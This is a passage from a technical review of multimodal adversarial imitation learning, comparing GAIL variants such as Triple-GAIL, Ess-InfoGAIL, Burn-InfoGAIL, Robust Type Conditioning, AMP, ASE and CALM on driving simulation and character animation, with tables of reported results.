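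Uneven data can still cause trouble when the discriminator doesn't receive the label, because its reward can then conflict with the classifier's. Suppose the policy follows its labels and takes each of two routes half the time, while 90% of the experts take the common one. With the best discriminator, GAIL's reward is 1.03 on the common route and 0.18 on the rare one. A policy given the label for the rare route would therefore gain 0.85 in GAIL reward by taking the common route instead. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, following the label adds 2.20 times the weight on the classifier's reward. This exceeds 0.85 when the weight is 1, but not when it is 0.3. A conditional discriminator avoids the conflict because it compares each route only with demonstrations of the same route.

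*BAGAIL* (2024) addresses this balance between realism and correct classification with a discriminator that rewards the policy only for behaviour that is both realistic and of the requested kind. The policy starts from behaviour cloning with labels. The paper reports that most earlier methods needed similar amounts of data for each strategy, and otherwise tended to collapse or learn only the most common one.

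### Triple-GAIL: learning when to use each strategy

Labels tell a policy how to change lanes, but in traffic it also has to decide when. Fei and colleagues therefore trained a third network, the selector C, which predicts the label from the current state and the previous action. The policy then acts on that label. The discriminator D receives a state, an action and a label, and estimates whether the combination is fake. The objective is

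min over π and C, max over D:  E_E[log(1 − D(s,a,c))] + ω·E_π[log D(s,a,c)] + (1 − ω)·E_C[log D(s,a,c)] + λ_E·R_E + λ_G·R_G − λ_H·H(π)

The first term covers the experts' labelled data. The second covers actions the policy chose for a given label, and the third covers labels the selector chose for given behaviour. The weight ω balances the second and third terms. R_E is the selector's prediction error on the experts' labels. R_G is its error on the policy's runs, whose labels are known because the policy received them as inputs.

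Without the terms R_E and R_G, the ideal solution only makes the weighted mixture of the policy's and the selector's data match the experts' data, so errors in one could offset errors in the other. Fei and colleagues proved that, in this ideal case, adding both terms leaves a single equilibrium, where the policy's data and the selector's data each match the experts' data.

The driving test used recordings from a busy American motorway, with 50 runs each for changing lanes to the left, staying in lane and changing lanes to the right. A run succeeds if the car gets through the road section without a collision. The last three columns give a KL divergence between the positions of the policy's car and those of the experts' cars. Its scale is hard to interpret, so the values are useful only for comparing methods.

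| Method | Success | Left change | Stay in lane | Right change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 6.8% | 3,827 | 4,008 | 2,581 |
| GAIL | 73.9% | 1,764 | 1,893 | 606 |
| Conditional GAIL with a separate selector | 65.5% | 1,297 | 1,892 | 977 |
| Triple-GAIL | 80.9% | 447 | 685 | 392 |

Conditional GAIL crashed more often than plain GAIL, so adding labels did not help by itself. Its selector, which was trained separately and then fixed, chose the right label 83.2% of the time. Triple-GAIL's selector was right 90.7% of the time, but this fell to 81.3% without R_G and 69.6% without R_E.

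The second test was a simplified strategy game with two built-in opponents. The experts used a different plan against each, winning over 90% of games with the right plan and 38% or 54% with the wrong one. Triple-GAIL won 73.9% and 68.3% of its games against the two opponents. Given the correct labels, it won 78.9% and 76.3%, still at least 14 points below the experts, so most of the shortfall came from carrying out the plans rather than choosing between them.

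Fei and colleagues left out InfoGAIL and ACGAIL because those methods need someone to specify the label when the policy runs. The tests support learning the selector and the policy together, but they provide little evidence about rare strategies because neither used uneven amounts of data.

### Ess-InfoGAIL: labels for a small part of the data

Labelling every demonstration takes a lot of work. Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Ess-InfoGAIL*, labelled between 0.5% and 2% of theirs. The policy receives a discrete code c for the strategy and a continuous code ε, between −1 and 1, for variations in style. One round of training goes as follows:

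1. Draw c from the learned proportions and ε at random, and run the policy with both.
2. Train the discriminator to separate the policy's pairs from the unlabelled demonstrations.
3. Train Q to predict the labels on the labelled demonstrations. Q also trains on the unlabelled ones, as described below.
4. Update the policy with PPO, rewarding it for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the experts and from which the encoders can recover the codes. Update the proportions in the same step, using Gumbel-Softmax.

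Step 3 is the most important change because InfoGAIL trains Q only on the policy's own behaviour, whereas here the labels determine what Q learns to detect. If the labels describe the route, a policy that uses its code to select the speed gets a low reward from Q.

Q is trained on unlabelled demonstrations with *regularised information maximisation* (RIM). RIM rewards Q for making confident predictions whose overall proportions match the learned proportions of the codes, and penalises complexity. The next table shows RIM's loss for the drivers without the complexity penalty. This loss is the average entropy of Q's predictions plus the KL divergence of their overall proportions from the prior.

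| How Q sorts the demonstrations | Loss with a 50/50 prior | Loss with a 90/10 prior |
|---|---|---|
| By route | 0.368 | 0 |
| By speed | 0 | 0.511 |
| All as the common route | 0.693 | 0.105 |
| 50/50 for every demonstration | 0.693 | 1.204 |

With the wrong prior, RIM would push Q toward sorting the drivers by speed. The right prior makes sorting by route the best of these options, but any other difference that split the drivers 90/10 would score equally well, so RIM still needs the labels.

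### What the labels achieved

Fu and colleagues tested their method on paths in a plane, two robot arms, a walker and a humanoid. The most common strategy had 20 times as many demonstrations as the rarest in the plane task and 100 times as many in the others. The table gives the average NMI over ten seeds, with 50 runs per seed. Fu and colleagues also adapted Ojha and colleagues' method as Elastic-InfoGAIL, which uses learned proportions and a contrastive loss but no labels.

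| Method | Labels | 2D paths, 4 modes | Reacher, 6 | Pusher, 6 | Walker, 3 | Humanoid, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | None | 0.392 | 0.153 | 0.376 | 0.439 | 0.388 |
| InfoGAIL | None | 0.742 | 0.301 | 0.604 | 0.657 | 0.550 |
| Elastic-InfoGAIL | None | 0.773 | 0.311 | 0.650 | 0.615 | 0.503 |
| ACGAIL | All | 0.783 | 0.537 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.544 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.5–2% | 0.910 | 0.662 | 0.906 | 0.755 | 0.696 |

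Across the five tasks, InfoGAIL averages 0.571 and Elastic-InfoGAIL 0.570, so learning the proportions without labels gave no overall benefit. Fu and colleagues used random noise for the contrastive loss, and they think this kind of loss is less effective without images.

Ess-InfoGAIL averages 0.786. It still reaches 0.747 without the learned proportions and 0.740 without RIM, which suggests that the labels account for most of the improvement. This fits the example of the drivers, where the proportions alone do not determine which difference the code should control.

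Ess-InfoGAIL's better performance than ACGAIL is more surprising, because ACGAIL had labels for all the data. Fu and colleagues suggest that ACGAIL's classifier learned poorly because its data were uneven, whereas their small labelled set had equal amounts of each strategy. If so, giving more weight to the rare strategies in ACGAIL's training might remove much of Ess-InfoGAIL's advantage, but they didn't test this.

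The balanced labels may also have supplied a lot of information about rare strategies. In Reacher, labelling 0.1% of the data gave two labelled runs per target, so the usual 0.5% gave about ten. At the highest imbalance tested, the unlabelled data held only about two runs for each of the rarest targets. A real user would have to find those rare examples before labelling them, which could take much longer than one would expect from the small percentage.

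The task rewards are better evidence than NMI that Ess-InfoGAIL kept all three strategies on the walker and the humanoid, because a policy that has lost one of the three can still have an NMI of 0.73. Averaged over the strategies and normalised, the rewards were 0.91 for the walker and 0.92 for the humanoid, compared with 0.55 and 0.53 for InfoGAIL. Such high rewards would be hard to reach with a whole strategy missing. On Reacher, the reward was 0.93 for Ess-InfoGAIL, 0.62 for ACGAIL and 0.22 for InfoGAIL.

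### More uneven data and more strategies

Fu and colleagues also varied the number of targets in Reacher and their imbalance, meaning the ratio between the most and least common targets.

| Reacher test | InfoGAIL, NMI | Ess-InfoGAIL, NMI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 targets, imbalance 20 | 0.328 | 0.704 |
| 6 targets, imbalance 100 | 0.301 | 0.662 |
| 6 targets, imbalance 200 | 0.291 | 0.625 |
| 2 targets | 0.329 | 0.711 |
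| 12 targets | 0.298 | 0.613 |

InfoGAIL did almost as badly with an imbalance ratio of 20 as with 200, and the scores varied little between seeds. Severe imbalance therefore can't fully explain its failure. The lowest ratio tested was 20, and a test with equal amounts of data would have helped show how much imbalance matters. A similar method had reached all four targets in Hausman and colleagues' version of Reacher, so details of the task or the training may matter a great deal.

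The score of 0.329 with two targets looks especially poor. With two equally reliable codes, it would mean that each code reached its own target about 82% of the time. That figure is uncertain because the same test had an ENT of 1.031, and the maximum for two codes and two targets is 0.693 in nats or 1 in bits. The test may have used more codes than targets, or a different formula.

The scores for different numbers of targets are also hard to compare, because NMI is above 0 by chance in small samples and this chance level rises with the number of targets. With 50 runs spread evenly over six codes and six targets, unrelated codes would score about 0.18 on average, more than GAIL's 0.153. InfoGAIL may therefore get worse as the number of targets rises, even though its scores are nearly constant.

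### Fewer labels and an unknown number of strategies

Fu and colleagues list two limitations of Ess-InfoGAIL: it needs a few labelled examples of every strategy, and the user must set the number of strategies beforehand. The number of modes can be hard to know when nobody has sorted the demonstrations, though Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, in their 2025 survey, describe InfoGAIL as "only" requiring this number. Some inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate the number of intentions from unlabelled demonstrations during training, which might offer a way to choose the number of codes.

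Fu and colleagues' 2025 work on dog movements still fixed the number of gaits at five and used labels for less than 5% of the data. They replaced the Gumbel-Softmax step with a simpler one, averaging Q's predictions over the unlabelled recordings and drawing codes in those proportions. This makes the prior match Q's predictions by construction, which removes the part of RIM meant to prevent degenerate solutions. If Q began to classify jumps as walking, the policy would practise jumping less often. The method relies on the labelled examples to prevent this, and the researchers duplicated some of them to balance the gaits.

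*Semi-Supervised One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2024) uses a different kind of label, which pairs demonstrations of the same task. A first network learns from a small set of these pairs. The method then groups a large unlabelled set of demonstrations by the similarity of that network's codes, and uses the groups as extra labels to train a second network. The second network outperformed the first. Pairing also suits strategies, since a person can often see that two drivers did the same thing without a complete list of driving strategies. However, the method has no discriminator, so its results don't show whether such labels would work in GAIL.

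Rare behaviour is also a problem for cloning. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) proves that weighting every state-action pair equally leads to policies that focus on the most common behaviours, and it proposes learning better weights. Such weights help a robot learn rare skills, but they could make rare choices too frequent in a simulation of real drivers. A policy with a separate code for each strategy can avoid this conflict by training equally on all the strategies and drawing the codes in realistic proportions afterwards.

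A cloning method can sometimes keep rare choices without labels. In *IMLE Policy* (2025), a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and near the edges most demonstrations push it towards the closer side. The paper's method still pushed the block in both directions there, while a policy based on diffusion, another kind of generative model, favoured one direction.

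## Choosing the code when the policy is used: driving studies (2017 to 2023)

A policy with a latent code needs a code for each new run, so it can imitate well throughout training and still drive badly afterwards if the code is chosen poorly. Choosing the code at random is enough if the goal is a realistic mix of traffic. For example, if a policy has one code for each of four equally common driving styles, it will reproduce that mix when every simulated car draws its code at random.

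A random draw works much worse when the policy has to continue a particular driver's behaviour. If a simulation starts from a recording of an aggressive driver and the policy then takes over the car, the draw picks that driver's code only one time in four. In many of the other runs, the car starts out fast and close to the vehicle in front, then drops back because it has the code for a cautious driver, a change of style that no driver in the recordings made.

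InfoGAIL has this problem because it draws its codes at random. VAE-GAIL can instead encode a recording of the driver, but its encoder may store chance events as if they were part of the driver's style.

### Burn-InfoGAIL

Kuefler and Kochenderfer addressed the first problem in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*. In their set-up, an expert drives for a short stretch, the "burn-in demonstration", and then the policy takes over, as when a driver switches on automated steering. Their method, Burn-InfoGAIL, infers the code from this stretch. One round of training goes as follows:

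1. The network Q guesses a code for each state-action pair in the burn-in, and the most frequent guess becomes the code for the run.
2. The policy continues from where the expert stopped, with the code held fixed.
3. The discriminator, Q and the policy then train much as they do in InfoGAIL.

The objective is

max over π and Q, min over D:  E_π[D(s,a)] − E_E[D(s,a)] − C(π,Q) + λ·H(Q̄)

D is an unrestricted score that is high for the expert's pairs, the reverse of the usual convention. The paper swaps the maximum and minimum in print, but its description of the training fits the version given here. C is the average of −log Q for the correct code, as in InfoGAIL. Q̄ is the average of Q's predictions over all the burn-ins, and H(Q̄) is its entropy.

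The entropy term is necessary because Q now produces the labels it later predicts. If Q gives every burn-in the same code, its predictions are always right and C falls to 0, but the code carries no information. This happened when Kuefler and Kochenderfer set λ to 0. With λ at 500, Q used all the codes, and they partly matched the drivers' real styles.

However, the entropy term only makes Q use the codes equally often, regardless of which differences between drivers the codes represent. Equal use is also appropriate only when every style is equally common in the data, and the researchers left other cases to future work.

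### How well the codes matched the drivers

The experts were rule-based programs on a simulated oval track, with four styles:

| Style | Speed and acceleration | Gap to the car in front |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | High | Small |
| Speeder | High | Large |
| Tailgating | Low | Small |
| Passive | Low | Large |

Each car also had its own preferred speed, so cars with the same style did not behave identically. There were 960 demonstrations for training and 480 for validation, each lasting five seconds.

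The researchers compared Q's codes with the true styles, which training had not used. Their measure was *adjusted mutual information* (AMI), which corrects for the agreement that unrelated labels would show by chance:

AMI = (I − expected I) / (maximum I − expected I)

I is the mutual information between codes and styles, and the expected I is its average for random labels with the same group sizes.

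| Method | Uses style labels? | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | No | 0.00 |
| InfoGAIL | No | 0.16 |
| VAE, then k-means | No | 0.24 |
| Burn-InfoGAIL | No | 0.38 |
| Support vector machine | Yes | 0.95 |

Burn-InfoGAIL more than doubled InfoGAIL's score, but the results of the classifier trained with labels show that the recordings contained far more information about style than either method recovered. If Q's mistakes were spread evenly, Burn-InfoGAIL's AMI of 0.38 would mean that Q identified the style correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for InfoGAIL.

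Q may have confused some styles more than others, though. If it had used all four codes equally but separated only the fast styles from the slow ones, its AMI would have been about 0.5, so a score of 0.38 is not evidence that Q could tell tailgaters from passive drivers. When the researchers chose codes by hand, one code produced fast driving with many lane changes, another produced slow driving with few, and the other two fell in between. They had also picked the trained model with the highest AMI, which a user without labels could not do.

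### How well the policy continued a driver's behaviour

In the driving test, each policy took over from an expert in 1,000 situations and drove for 30 seconds. Burn-InfoGAIL stayed closest to the expert's speed and position over the longest period. GAIL kept to the driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards average behaviour. The VAE, which also inferred its code from the burn-in, kept nearly the right speed, but it was trained only by cloning and usually left the road.

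The next table gives the share of time steps with each kind of failure. Runs continued after a failure, so one mistake could count many times.

| Method | Off the road | In a collision | Driving backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 7.4% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| InfoGAIL | 3.3% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| GAIL | 16.5% | 5.9% | 17.7% |
| VAE | 75.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

InfoGAIL left the road less often than Burn-InfoGAIL but did worse on the other two measures. None of the policies drove as safely as the experts, who hardly ever failed in any of these ways.

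InfoGAIL used the same network as Burn-InfoGAIL but drew its code at random, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing a suitable code from the benefit of the new training objective. A useful extra test would have been to train InfoGAIL as usual and then use its own Q to choose the code from the burn-in.

### When the code stores a chance event

Burn-InfoGAIL's code comes only from what happened before the policy took over, whereas an encoder that reads a whole demonstration also has access to what happened later. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023) showed why this can be dangerous. The recorded trajectory is affected both by the driver's internal choices, such as route and level of attention, and by external events, such as a traffic light changing or another car braking. An encoder can store either in the code.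 A simulator can safely draw the internal choices at random, but the driver has to react to the external events.

Suppose a light turns green after 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds, with equal probability, and every expert sets off as soon as it does. An encoder could store the departure time in the code. The policy could then reproduce every demonstration by waiting for the stored time, without using the light.

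After training, the code comes from a random draw, which has no connection with the new light.

| What happens with a random code | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The car sets off on red | 37.5% |
| The car sets off as the light turns green | 25% |
| The car stays still after the light turns green | 37.5% |

The policy still starts a quarter of its runs at each of the four times, as the experts did. It would get a perfect score on a test that compared only departure times, although it drives through a red light in more than a third of its runs.

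Igl and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the policy reproduces the training data perfectly, that the code repeats some of the information the state gives about the action, and that the policy still relies on the code as much after training. Its actions must then carry less information about the state than the experts' do. In the example, an expert's departure time carries log 4 = 1.39 nats of information about the light, enough to tell exactly when it changed, while the policy's carries none.

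The policy could avoid this by responding to the light, which would also reproduce every demonstration perfectly. A VAE's KL penalty favours that solution, because storing the departure time adds 1.39 nats to the code. But the policy may learn much more easily from a code that gives the departure time directly than from a light among many other inputs, and a weak penalty does little to prevent this.

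Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2023) provide separate evidence in *TrafficBots* that the penalty matters. They trained a VAE-style traffic model in which each road user has a fixed "personality" code. When they loosened the KL penalty, the model replayed recorded scenes more accurately, and its average position error fell from 0.80 to 0.47 metres. But when it had to predict a scene without access to the future, the error of the best of six predictions rose from 1.49 to 1.65 metres. The researchers concluded that the code had memorised the recorded future.

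Codes designed by hand can have the same fault. In earlier models, a car's "goal" was often its last recorded position. If the car was waiting at a red light when the recording ended, its goal was the stop line, and the policy could learn to stop there whatever the colour of the light. TrafficBots replaced this goal with a destination further along the road.

### Robust Type Conditioning

Igl and colleagues call their remedy Robust Type Conditioning (RTC), where "type" is their word for the code. It trains the policy with two sources of codes:

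1. For some of the demonstrations in each batch, the code comes from the encoder. The policy trains to reproduce the demonstration and to satisfy a discriminator, and a KL term keeps the encoder's codes close to a learned prior.
2. For the rest, the code comes from the prior. There is no matching demonstration to reproduce, so only the discriminator judges the run.

The second source exposes a policy that follows stored departure times. Under a random code, such a policy sometimes sets off on red, which a good discriminator penalises because no expert did it. The policy's input does not show where the code came from, so the safe solution is to respond to the light under every code. The policy can still use the code for internal choices, such as whether to turn left or right, because the discriminator rates every choice that the experts made as realistic.

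Unlike the discriminator in VAE-GAIL, this one doesn't receive the code, so it can score runs whose codes don't come from any demonstration. Only the reproduction loss links the codes to the experts' strategies, as the cloning loss does in SOG-GAIL.

### Results on the toy task

The toy task, the Double Goal Problem, has two slowly moving goals on a plane. The expert heads for the lower one 75% of the time. The choice of goal is internal, while the goals' starting positions and directions are random external events. The researchers measured skill by how long the agent stayed close to either goal, and variety by the JS divergence between the agent's and the expert's choices of goal.

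The researchers built the other methods on MGAIL, a version of GAIL in which gradients pass directly through the simulator. Averaged over 20 seeds, RTC was more skilful than MGAIL and matched the expert's choices much better. Adding InfoGAIL's mutual-information term to MGAIL reduced skill without improving the match. They also tested a "naive hierarchy", which has an encoder and a discriminator but never trains with codes from the prior. It matched the expert's choices very well but was less skilful.

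### Results on real traffic

The larger test used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 487,000 nine-second recordings of real traffic. Lower is better in every result column. The first two columns measure the realism of single runs. The "closest run" column gives the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of 16 simulated ones, so it is low if the policy covers what the driver did. The last two columns give JS divergences, multiplied by 1,000, for the curvature of the lanes chosen at junctions and for the distance travelled.

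| Method | Collisions | Time off road | Closest run | Lane choice | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 1.16% | 0.68% | – | – | – |
| MGAIL | 5.39% | 0.89% | 1.34 m | 1.32 | 3.81 |
| With InfoGAIL's term, discrete code | 4.82% | 0.84% | 1.35 m | 0.77 | 4.01 |
| Naive hierarchy | 35.08% | 1.83% | 1.12 m | 1.76 | 2.54 |
| RTC, continuous code | 4.23% | 0.68% | 1.15 m | 0.43 | 2.17 |
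| RTC, discrete code | 4.21% | 0.74% | 1.12 m | 0.89 | 2.56 |

The naive hierarchy behaved like the car at the traffic light. It covered the recorded paths as well as RTC did and travelled nearly as far, but it collided about eight times as often. Its objective also included a discriminator, so the difference is good evidence that training with random codes, rather than the discriminator, prevents the extra collisions. RTC still collided more than three times as often as the recorded drivers.

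The evidence that RTC preserves more variety is less consistent. It clearly improved on MGAIL in the closest-run and distance columns, but on lane choice the discrete version did no better than InfoGAIL's term, and results varied a lot between training runs. All the divergences were also below 0.007, on a scale whose maximum is at least 0.69. The divergences pool every scene, so a policy that always turned left at one junction and always right at another could still score well.

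### Which method has which problem

| Method | Source of the code for a new run | Can the code follow a particular driver? | Can it store later chance events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAIL | Random draw | No | No |
| Burn-InfoGAIL | Q's guess from the burn-in | Yes, if Q recognises the style | No |
| VAE-GAIL | An encoded demonstration, or the prior | Yes, if there is a recording of the driver | Yes |
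| RTC | Learned prior | Not as tested | Yes, but training discourages the policy from relying on them |

InfoGAIL draws its code before the run and independently of it, so the code cannot contain information about later events. But the code also contains no information about the driver whose car the policy takes over.

VAE-GAIL has the opposite problem, because its code can store chance events. Igl and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues considered only deterministic environments, which have no such events, so their good results with robots don't show that the method would be safe in traffic. Igl and colleagues did not test VAE-GAIL itself. The most similar method they tested was the naive hierarchy, whose discriminator, unlike VAE-GAIL's, did not receive the code.

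### Traffic models since 2024

Recent traffic models still use codes for driving style, but mostly without GAIL. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that adversarial imitation remains hard to scale to many interacting vehicles.

Several newer models have an encoder that reads the future during training, so their codes could store chance events. In *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator* (Lu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), each driver has a continuous code for style and one of six codes for intention. The style encoder reads the whole recording, but in simulation the model draws each driver's style from a fixed prior. The model scored 0.754 for realism on Waymo's public benchmark, close to the 0.760 of the best model in the paper's comparison. The evidence that its codes control style is one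 set of example trajectories, and the researchers didn't test whether the codes also stored chance events.

*IntTrajSim* (2025), a model of junctions with traffic lights, has 25 discrete codes. Its encoder also takes the future as input, but its prior depends on each car's past. This is a compromise between the two ways of choosing a code, because the draw is still random but can favour codes that suit how the car has driven so far.

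Zhang, Sakaridis and Van Gool (2024), in *TrafficBots V1.5*, used codes from the prior in 10% of training episodes, which resembles RTC without the discriminator. They did not test how much this helped. Their model scored 0.699 on the same benchmark, while the leading model of 2024 scored 0.756 without a personality code.

Another approach is to calculate the code from measurable features of the driving. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, score each recorded driver on safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration, then subtract a baseline for the scene so that an easy road doesn't make a driver appear careful. A user can set the resulting code directly. The baseline corrects for differences between scenes, but it may not correct for chance events within a scene, so a driver who spent most of a recording at a red light could still look slow.

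*Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to Burn-InfoGAIL. It uses an encoder to infer a style from each vehicle's recent motion. The policy learns first by supervised imitation, then by reinforcement learning with the reward log(q/p), where q and p are the frequencies of features such as time to collision in real and simulated traffic, respectively. This reward has the same form as AIRL's but uses simple counts instead of a discriminator. The complete method brought interactions much closer to those in real traffic, but this doesn't show how much the style code contributed.

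Simulated cars can also react to information about each other that they shouldn't have. *CaFe* (Tung, Phoolari and colleagues, 2026) studied simulators in which a user gives one car a written instruction, such as to cut in late. Other cars sometimes braked before the manoeuvre began, because the instruction had influenced them through the shared model. To detect this, the researchers ran each scene twice, removing the instruction the second time but keeping the random numbers and the instructed car's movements the same. In existing designs, 23% to 83% of nearby cars without instructions moved differently between the two runs.

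A similar paired test would work for latent codes. An engineer could run the policy twice with the same code and random numbers, changing only the time the light turns green, and check whether the car's departure time changes with it.

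## Latent codes for animated characters and legged robots (2021 to 2026)

Motion capture records the positions of an actor's joints many times a second. A collection for training simulated characters can contain more than a hundred clips of walking, running, turning and fighting, whereas most earlier tests used two to eight strategies. From 2021 on, animation and robotics researchers scaled up GAIL to learn from such collections and encountered mode collapse again.

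Their remedies use the two ideas from 2017. A system called ASE rewards mutual information between the code and the movement, as InfoGAIL does. Its successor, CALM, encodes recordings and gives the code to the discriminator, as VAE-GAIL does. CALM gave users far more control over the character than ASE did, but only slightly more variety.

### Adversarial Motion Priors

Motion-capture clips contain poses but not the actions that produced them. In *AMP* (Adversarial Motion Priors), Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) therefore gave the discriminator two successive states instead of a state and an action. They added the discriminator's reward to a task reward, such as one for moving in a given direction at a given speed. The policy has no latent code.

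AMP's discriminator learns to output 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the policy's, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention. The reward is

max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²)

The best discriminator minimises p(D − 1)² + q(D + 1)², where p is the frequency of a transition in the data and q is its frequency in the policy's runs. This gives D* = (p − q)/(p + q) and a reward of 1 − (q/(p + q))². The reward cannot exceed 1, which helps keep training stable but weakens the pull back towards a rare behaviour. The table shows the average push towards passing on the right in the earlier example with one obstacle. The two rewards have similar scales, since a policy that matches the experts earns 0.69 with GAIL and 0.75 with AMP.

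| Share of right passes | Push with GAIL's reward | Push with AMP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.121 | 0.035 |
| 1% | 0.035 | 0.0044 |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.0004 |

Difficult movements have a further disadvantage, because most runs end when the character falls. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 30 actions a second, a flip that ends in a fall after one second earns at most 26 times the maximum reward for a single step. A character that stays on its feet for 20 seconds earns more than that if each step earns just over a quarter of the maximum. When Peng and colleagues trained a character on a single clip of a front flip, it learned to shuffle forwards instead.

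AMP starts each run at a random point in a random clip, so the policy regularly begins partway through a rare movement, but it doesn't have to finish that movement. Peng and colleagues warn that when the collection of clips is large and varied, the policy tends to imitate only a small subset of them, even if others would suit the task better.

The task can help preserve some variety in behaviour. Trained on 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, the character walked when the target speed was about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5. A policy trained only on walking clips never ran and did not reach the higher target speeds. The character kept all three gaits because it needed them to match the range of target speeds, so the task would not help preserve two strategies that work equally well.

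### ASE: mutual information on a larger scale

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ASE*, or Adversarial Skill Embeddings, removed the task from the first stage of training and added a latent code z. The policy learns to maximise

−JS(policy's transitions, recorded transitions) + β·I(transition; z)

This is InfoGAIL's objective with transitions in place of state-action pairs. Peng and colleagues cite both InfoGAIL and Hausman and colleagues' paper, and say that such methods had worked only on simpler systems. They trained a humanoid with a sword and shield on 187 clips, about 30 minutes of motion. Training took more than 10 billion simulated steps, over 130 times as many as Ho and Ermon used for their humanoid.

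The codes are points on a sphere. To draw one, the program takes a vector of Gaussian random numbers and divides it by its length. No code can then lie far from the ones the policy has practised with, which matters because a second policy later chooses codes to carry out tasks. An encoder guesses the code from each transition, and the policy's reward is

−log(1 − D(s,s′)) + β·κ·μ(s,s′)·z + constant

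Here μ is the encoder's prediction of z, also a point on the sphere, and κ is a fixed scale. The product μ·z is 1 when the prediction equals z and −1 when it is the opposite point on the sphere. Like InfoGAIL's Q, the encoder trains only on the policy's own runs, so the objective doesn't tie a code to a particular clip.

Peng and colleagues found that a policy could settle into the behaviour for its first code and ignore later changes. They therefore changed the code during runs and added a *diversity term*, which penalises

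(KL(π(·|s,z₁) ‖ π(·|s,z₂)) / d(z₁,z₂) − 1)²

The distance d is ½(1 − z₁·z₂), which is 0 for identical codes and 1 for opposite ones. The term pushes the policy toward actions that differ in proportion to the distance between their codes. It acts directly on the policy network's outputs, so it can enlarge a small difference between the actions for two codes without first needing exploration to find new actions.

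The required difference is small, though, and a slightly different way of holding the shield might be enough. The policy is a Gaussian of fixed width, so the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the two average actions, measured in standard deviations. For opposite codes, the target is 1, which is reached when the averages are 1.4 standard deviations apart across all 31 action components combined.

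### What ASE's coverage tests measure

To measure variety, Peng and colleagues ran the policy 1,000 times with random codes. They matched each transition to the most similar one in the collection and assigned each run to the clip with the most matches. Without the mutual-information reward and the diversity term, a large share of the runs matched a single clip of the character standing idle. Adding both spread the runs much more evenly across the clips.

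This test can detect severe mode dropping, but it doesn't measure skill, because it matches every run to the closest clip, even when the match is poor. Runs can also spread over many clips that all show nearly the same walk.

A second test changed the code partway through each run and recorded the clips before and after the change. ASE produced about 10% of all possible transitions between clips, and far fewer without the two terms. The 10% is hard to interpret because about 1,000 runs can show at most 3% of the 34,969 ordered pairs of 187 clips. The figure must therefore refer to a smaller set, probably the 50 most common clips. Even a policy that produced all 2,500 ordered pairs of those clips equally often would show only about 33% of them in 1,000 runs.

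Peng and colleagues also trained a second policy to carry out five tasks by choosing codes. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Neither term | Diversity term only | Mutual information only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point with the sword | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Match a speed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Steer | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Go to a place | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
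| Strike a target | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Most of the benefit came from the mutual-information reward. The diversity term made transitions between clips more common but hardly changed the scores once that reward was present. This is good evidence that InfoGAIL's idea can produce useful skills in a complicated body, but weaker evidence about coverage. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ASE is still prone to mode collapse and cannot capture all the variety in a large collection of clips.

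### CALM: an encoder and a conditional discriminator

A user of ASE who wants a particular kick has no reliable way to find its code. Tessler, Kasten and colleagues (2023), in *CALM*, or Conditional Adversarial Latent Models, blamed both this and ASE's mode collapse on the missing link between clips and codes. One round of their training goes as follows:

1. Draw a two-second piece of a clip and encode it as a point on a sphere.
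2. Run the policy with that code, switching to the code of another piece at random times.
3. Train the discriminator, which also receives the code, to tell the recorded piece from the policy's movement.
4. Update the policy with PPO, and adjust the encoder in the direction that improves the policy's reward.

CALM has the same main parts as VAE-GAIL, though it doesn't cite that paper. The most important difference, in step 4, is that VAE-GAIL trains its encoder to reconstruct demonstrations and then freezes it, while CALM trains its encoder together with the policy. CALM also adds two losses to organise the codes. One encourages overlapping pieces of a clip to have similar codes, and the other spreads the codes over the sphere, which discourages the encoder from giving every clip the same code.

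CALM also trains the discriminator on *negative samples*, which pair a real movement with a random code and are labeled fake. Without them, a conditional discriminator could learn to ignore the code and, like plain GAIL's discriminator, check only whether a movement looks real.

Tessler and colleagues trained CALM on 160 clips and compared it with ASE. To measure variety, they ran each policy with random codes and used a classifier to identify the clip behind each movement. The resulting Inception score is the effective number of clips a policy performs, so a policy that performed 20 clips equally often and unmistakably would score 20. To test how well the codes controlled movement, they encoded 40 clips, had each policy perform every clip three times, and asked people whether the result resembled the original.

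| Method | Effective number of clips | Judged similar to the requested clip |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 18.6 | 35% |
| CALM | 19.8 | 78% |
| CALM without negative samples | 15.7 | 62% |
| CALM without negative samples or the two losses on codes | 12.8 | 61% |

Compared with ASE, CALM more than doubled the rate at which people recognised the requested movement, but it raised the variety score by only 6%. The conditional discriminator improved control in this test, but without negative samples CALM's variety fell below ASE's, even though the discriminator still received the code.

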